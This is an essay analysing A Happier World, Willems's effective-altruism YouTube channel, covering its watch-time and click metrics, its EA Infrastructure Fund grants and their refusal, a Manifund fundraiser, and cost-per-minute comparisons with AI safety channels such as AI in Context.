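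Willems thought a collaborator willing to put time into the project would help most. In the funding post, he explains that his earlier projects with other people had gone faster and that a partner would add accountability. He wrote in another Forum comment that working alongside a supportive person does more for him than any other productivity technique, but that it has to be in person and he has difficulty creating such an environment. This suggests that remote freelancers providing scripts or edits would have solved only part of the problem.

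A year earlier, Willems had tried to find out what was wrong with the videos themselves. In March 2023 he asked Forum readers to fill in a survey about the channel's "pain points", so that he could fix them and grow faster. He particularly wanted answers from people who had never heard of the channel or never watched it, which was sensible because most of the viewers he needed were also unfamiliar with it. But he expected the full survey to take them about 30 minutes, compared with 10 for people who knew the videos, and few people will spend that long on a survey about a channel they don't watch. The post got 9 karma and no comments. Willems's list of Forum posts includes no later one with the results, and he doesn't cite the survey when he explains the change of style.

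As with the pandemic video, Forum readers could also hardly judge what newcomers would keep watching. YouTube's statistics record when viewers stop watching, so they are probably more useful for this question than any survey of people in the movement.

### Watch time or action

In the funding post, Willems names three goals. The first is to have a positive impact by making people aware of large problems and encouraging them to act. The other two are to raise average watch time and total hours watched, and he says he can't achieve the first without them. He accepts that someone who wants to grow a channel should mainly make entertaining, profitable videos, but he insists on keeping to his core values while doing so.

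A later Forum essay urges people who make videos about existential risk to stop chasing views. It defines a creator's impact as views multiplied by impact per view, and argues that a view has an impact only if the viewer then does something they would not otherwise have done. It therefore recommends that creators measure behaviour, such as how many people click on a link to a course or petition each month. An established creator who turns to existential risk will lose some followers, but the essay argues that this doesn't matter if the old videos did nothing to reduce the risk.

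The essay is not about Willems, and he would accept some of it. He had already written that views mean nothing if people don't watch. He also looked for signs that viewers had acted. Several friends from outside the movement donated to effective charities after seeing his videos, and hundreds of viewers clicked on charity links he had left in the comments. Compared with the nearly 70,000 views in 2022 and 2023, hundreds of clicks would be about one per hundred views, and possibly far fewer. He doesn't know how much those viewers donated. His friends' donations are weaker evidence, because his friends may have been responding to him as much as to the videos.

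A video can do much better when it asks for one easy thing, even on a small channel. ControlAI worked with one such channel on "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which showed viewers how to email their political representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every forty views. But it is much easier to get viewers to send a seventeen-second email than to change careers, and nobody knows how many of the emails influenced a politician.

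The best defence of watch time is that many of the effects Willems cares about are slow. A nineteen-year-old who watches a video on pandemics may choose a degree two years later without clicking on anything, and counting clicks would push the channel towards requests that people can fulfil at once. The essay does warn creators not to swap a hard, valuable request for an easy one. Its formula also multiplies by views, so a channel that hardly anyone watches achieves little, however high its conversion rate. The writer founded one of the two courses the essay suggests sending viewers to, which doesn't make the advice wrong but is a reason to look for independent evidence that such courses lead people to act.

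*How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* takes a middle position and proposes judging channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar, so that a minute counts for more if the video is better or reaches people who matter more to the cause. One of Willems's donors, Anton Makiievskyi, reasoned similarly when he called the price per minute of attention good even at the channel's current size. That price depends on which minutes he meant, since it would be about eight times lower for 2,380 hours than for 300. *Doomers should try much harder to get famous* puts more weight on plain reach and treats an estimated one cent per view of an AI risk explainer as a very good deal, though it warns that the estimate is extremely uncertain.

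The best counterargument is that measuring attention slowly changes what people make. Willems went from covering the most important topics to covering any interesting topic related to effective altruism. Lead poisoning is clearly an important subject, but the next one that makes a good story may not be. If he counts only minutes watched, he won't be able to tell the difference from the figures.

For a channel this small, viewers' actions seem a better guide than watch time. Willems was so far from the 3,000 hours that a somewhat better year would not have earned him anything, but even a few hundred clicks can show which videos prompt people to act. He could have compared each video's clicks per thousand views with its average view duration. If the videos that people watched longest also produced the most clicks, he could reasonably have pursued watch time.

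The figures also bear on where in a video to ask viewers for something. According to the essay, a request at the start puts some viewers off but reaches more of the rest, while one at the end loses fewer views but gets fewer clicks. The average video lasts nearly twelve minutes and viewers leave after three and a half, so most of them will never hear advice that comes in the last minute.

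## The money: grants, a refusal and a public fundraiser

Grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) allowed Willems to spend three years making videos for a small audience. The fund collects donations and makes grants to projects that build the effective altruism movement, such as student groups, podcasts and surveys. It funded the channel from April 2021 until 1 March 2024, with some unpaid months between grants.

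### Three years of grants

Buck Shlegeris, then one of the EA Infrastructure Fund's managers, explained the first grant, of $24,000, in the fund's report on that round. He was very impressed by the pandemic video and hoped the money would give Willems the time and incentive to improve his skills. His argument was otherwise similar to the one for Rational Animations, then a new channel, which received $30,000.

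That argument started from Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Shlegeris thought the videos were valuable partly because they introduce people to the subject. He also suspected that giving another hour of material to people who had already heard five was pretty helpful for getting them more involved, and he thought the videos helped people who follow the field understand recent progress. A Happier World can also introduce people to a problem, but it covers lead poisoning in one video and farmed animals in another, so someone who becomes interested in either has little more to watch on the channel.

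Shlegeris thought Rational Animations' videos were nowhere near as well made as Miles's, and that the channel would most likely never produce much strong content. But he thought it might improve, and that even if it didn't, its makers would gain experience that other projects in the movement could use. If they asked for more money, he planned to judge them mostly on the quality of their work rather than on views or subscribers.

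The fund seems to have judged Willems by the same standard in late 2021, when it gave him $65,500. The single payment topped up the first grant and renewed it with a salary for twelve months. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) write in *September-December 2021* that he had made a variety of high-quality videos, some of which people in the movement had liked very much. They thought it was good for the movement to have such videos and people experienced in making them. They don't mention how many people watched.

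The two grants total $89,500. The fund must have paid him more later, because a year's salary awarded in late 2021 would have run out well before March 2024.

### The refusal

Willems applied for another renewal in January 2024. The fund turned him down without feedback on 8 March, a week after his last grant ended. He suspected that the fund doubted the channel would become popular enough, that it was unhappy with how slowly he made videos, and that a higher funding threshold had also contributed.

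He was right that grants had become harder to get. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors, collapsed in November 2022. In June 2023, Barnes and Zhang (2023) described the fund as significantly short of money and expected it to leave about $3.5 million of worthwhile grants unfunded over six months.

The fund accepted 78.5% of applications in the last four months of 2021, when Willems received his $65,500. It accepted 51% in 2022 and 28.3% between mid-June 2023 and March 2024, though both of these figures leave out applications it rejected without a full evaluation. Part of the drop probably reflects who applied, since student groups, whose applications tend to succeed, made up an unusually large share of applicants in late 2021.

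The best clue to what else had changed is a small grant from the same period as the refusal. The fund paid Astra Kamratowski $7,716 to make two animated videos for a YouTube channel that had only two so far and few viewers. According to the EA Infrastructure Fund's report for those months, many fund managers saw strong potential in popular YouTube channels. But their initial estimates left them fairly pessimistic about whether Kamratowski's videos would be good enough, and reach enough people, to justify the cost directly, so they made the grant mainly to find out whether they were wrong.

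That reason would hardly have helped Willems. He had made fourteen long videos, so the fund's managers already knew what his work looked like and how many people watched it, and they would have learned much less from another year. If they estimated his viewers per dollar too, they were using a test that Shlegeris had chosen not to rely on in 2021. Willems could have failed that test even if he had kept up the quality that won him the earlier grants.

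The fund was also narrowing its purpose. *EA Infrastructure Fund's plan to focus on principles first* (Parikh and Zhang, 2023) proposed concentrating on projects that help people work out how to do the most good across different causes, and leaving work on single causes to other funds. An introductory website on AI safety would be out of scope, but a podcast about a range of causes would still be in scope, as would a student magazine that covers biosecurity and factory farming for readers outside the movement. A Happier World resembles the podcast and the magazine, so the new focus alone probably doesn't explain the refusal.

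### The public request

In April 2024 Willems asked for $55,000 on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations publicly and donors can explain their decisions. The money would let him work on the channel full-time for a year. It would cover $30,000 of salary after tax, $10,000 of expenses (mostly for freelancers) and roughly $11,000 in tax, and he rounded the total up to be safe. He promised at least six long videos over the year and a short one every month, and hoped to make twice as many. He would return any unspent money if he found a lasting full-time job.

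Willems set a minimum of $10,000, which would pay for two months of work. In that time he would finish his video on wastewater monitoring and make at least one long video and three short ones. He estimated that tax would take about 44% of the $10,000, compared with 20% of the full $55,000, so a short grant was poor value for donors.

Willems had presented the channel as hits-based giving, so its poor cost-effectiveness so far didn't rule out funding it. A donor who backs twenty long shots can accept nineteen failures if the twentieth does more good than twenty safe grants would have done. But the donor has to believe that a success would be very large and that its probability isn't negligible.

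Willems thought Manifund's rules might be putting some donors off. If a project misses its minimum, the money returns to donors' Manifund balances, and they can only spend it on other projects. On 28 April he lowered the minimum to $2,500 so that donors could be more confident their money would reach him. But with less than $10,000, he could only promise to finish the wastewater video faster and to use any time left over for short clips or a shorter video.

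A donor, Jason, brought the campaign close to the new minimum, citing positive things they had read about Willems's work and some evidence that it was leading viewers to donate. That evidence was thin, since Willems didn't know how much the people who clicked on his charity links had given. Jason stopped short of the minimum because they wanted about 10% to come from someone else, as a sign that the project was worth funding. On the Forum, Jason also offered to buy backers' Manifund credit if the campaign failed, up to the $240 still missing.

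Anton Makiievskyi already liked the channel's cost per minute of attention and thought it could become at least ten times better. Austin Chen had liked the lead poisoning video and wished Willems luck. None of the three discussed how likely the channel was to become popular, although the case for funding it depended on that.

When the campaign passed its minimum, it had raised $2,790, about 5% of the full goal.

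### The wastewater video

Willems paused his job search and planned four weeks of full-time work, to be spread over five weeks ending on 21 June because he was also going to an effective altruism conference in London. At the deadline, the video still lacked music, much of its supporting footage and some small animations, and he wanted to improve the sound and colour. He showed donors the unfinished version, asked what he should cut, closed the fundraiser and went back to looking for work.

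He had started the video in January, so the delay supports his guess that the fund was worried about his speed. But the refusal also slowed him down. He wrote that before the donations he had tried to work on the video while job hunting and made little progress on either, because both took so much mental effort.

Jamie Harris, who had advised Willems on making videos faster, had also suggested other sources of income, such as the donation site Patreon, sponsorship, and making videos for EA organisations. Willems worried that these wouldn't give him enough financial security while the channel was so small, though he agreed that they could supplement donations. Making videos for organisations looks the most promising of these, because a client might pay for good work even if the channel had few viewers.

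Willems finished the wastewater video. He told Forum readers that it had taken two years, with several months-long breaks, and that he was very proud of it. Counting from January 2024, that puts the release around the start of 2026, roughly a year and a half after the donors' money ran out. Jeff Kaufman, who had offered to check its accuracy, appears in it with Will Bradshaw. Both are from SecureBio Detection, which works on detecting new pathogens.

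### Whether outreach was still a priority

After the fundraiser, Willems asked on the Forum whether the fund still prioritized outreach to a broad audience through YouTube channels, podcasts and other online media after its change of strategy. If it didn't, he wanted to know why. He acknowledged a personal interest in the answer, but said he believed such projects could be highly effective regardless of his involvement.

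Harris, by then a fund manager, replied that outreach was still in scope, but the post they were discussing didn't highlight it, partly because the fund already received quite a few such applications. Harris also had a vague impression that they were of lower quality on average. The post was probably *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for*, in which Harris asks for projects on clear thinking and integrity, the movement's reputation, and finding new sources of funding.

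This answer complicates Willems's claim of an untapped audience. There may be few videos about effective altruism on YouTube, but the fund had plenty of offers to make them.

EAIF still gave $154,800 to content related to effective altruism in 2024, or 11% of its grants, according to Besceli (2025) in *Marginal funding at EAIF*. A full year of A Happier World would have taken more than a third of the $154,800.

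### What a minute of attention costs

Makiievskyi didn't say what price per minute he had in mind. The table gives two estimates, neither by Willems, and both use the $55,000 he asked for as the cost of a year. One is based on all his views in 2023, assuming they lasted as long as the average, and the other only on the 300 public watch hours. The last row gives Mox's estimate for AI safety videos. Mox was launching a paid fellowship for people who make them.

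| | Cost per minute watched | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A Happier World, all 2023 views | $0.39 | 2.6 |
| A Happier World, public watch hours only | $3.06 | 0.3 |
| AI safety videos, estimate by Mox | less than $0.01 | 120 |

Even on the generous estimate, AI safety videos got about 46 times as much viewing per dollar as A Happier World. The tenfold improvement Makiievskyi hoped for would still leave A Happier World well behind.

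The comparison is somewhat unfair to Willems. Mox was using its figure to argue for more spending on such videos, and videos about AI danger attract far more viewers than videos about effective altruism. A few channels that have already succeeded can also strongly affect the average for a whole field. But the gap is very large, and these differences may not fully explain it.

At 120 minutes of viewing per dollar, $55,000 buys 6.6 million minutes. If another year gave the channel a one in twenty chance of taking off, a success would have to bring in 132 million minutes for donors to do equally well, or about 37 million views at the channel's average viewing time. A very popular channel can reach that number, but probably only after more years of work, which would also cost money.

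These figures treat every minute as equally valuable, unlike the quality-adjusted viewer-minutes in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*. For that study, published in September 2025, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch used a script to collect the views and length of every video on the channels they covered, and estimated how much of each video people watched. They then multiplied the minutes by three weights, which another Forum post, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, sets out in a formula:

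Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × quality of audience × fidelity of message × alignment of message

If a ten-minute video gets 1,000 views and people watch 40% of it on average, it has 4,000 viewer-minutes. If the audience is twice as valuable as usual and the other two weights are 1, the weighted total is 8,000. Chen and Abramovitch divide that total by what the channel spent.

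A Happier World would need to score about 3.6 times the average on each of the three weights to close a 46-fold gap through quality alone. That seems unlikely for a channel aimed at a general audience, even with careful scripts.

Rational Animations, which Willems had named as an example of quick success, ranked only eighth in the study, with or without the quality weights. Abramovitch put this down to its spending, which exceeded that of all the other channels combined. So a channel can grow very large and still be an expensive way to reach people. Miles ranked high. Abramovitch had asked around fifty people about their favourite AI safety creators, and they all named Miles first. That fits Shlegeris's view from 2021, but people who have a favourite AI safety creator are already interested in the subject, so their answers are weak evidence of what would win over a newcomer.

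*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* approves of the three weights but raises the familiar objection that watching a video isn't the same as acting on it. One commenter on the study thought "an estimate of the cost per view" would be a more accurate description. Another wanted the study to trace the steps from spending to reducing AI risk.

These are good objections to the ranking, but they justify a higher place for A Happier World only if its viewers act much more often than other channels' viewers do. The hundreds of clicks on charity links that Willems reports don't show that they do.

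### A better-funded channel

80,000 Hours launched its own channel, AI in Context, in 2025, with far more resources than Willems had. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?* lists two full-time staff, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd, and contractors for production, camera work, lighting and sound. The channel's first long video retold the *AI 2027* scenario. By the third day it had 178,000 views, more than twice as many as A Happier World gained in 2022 and 2023 combined, and it later passed 800,000.

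AI in Context didn't need the years of patience that Willems had asked of donors. But the effect of its funding is hard to separate from that of its popular subject and the backing of an organisation that had been publishing for over a decade.

Even with more staff, AI in Context found scriptwriting its biggest bottleneck, because it takes a long time to find the right structure, takeaways and emotional arc for a full script. The researchers and writers Willems hoped to hire might have been faster than he was, but the kind of script he wanted would probably still have been slow to write.

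The video's large audience also made it more important where its links led. One Forum commenter followed them to the 80,000 Hours job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commenter thought steering so many viewers towards these companies could do harm. A member of the job board's staff replied that the board doesn't list jobs at these companies that would make their AI systems more capable. Anyone who shares the commenter's worry might give some of those viewer-minutes a negative weight, in which case a larger audience would be worse.

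In the comments on *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos*, someone who works on animal welfare asked how the channel expected its videos to lead to change. The commenter hoped to learn from the answer because people keep calling for more animal welfare documentaries without clear evidence that existing ones are a cost-effective way to help animals.
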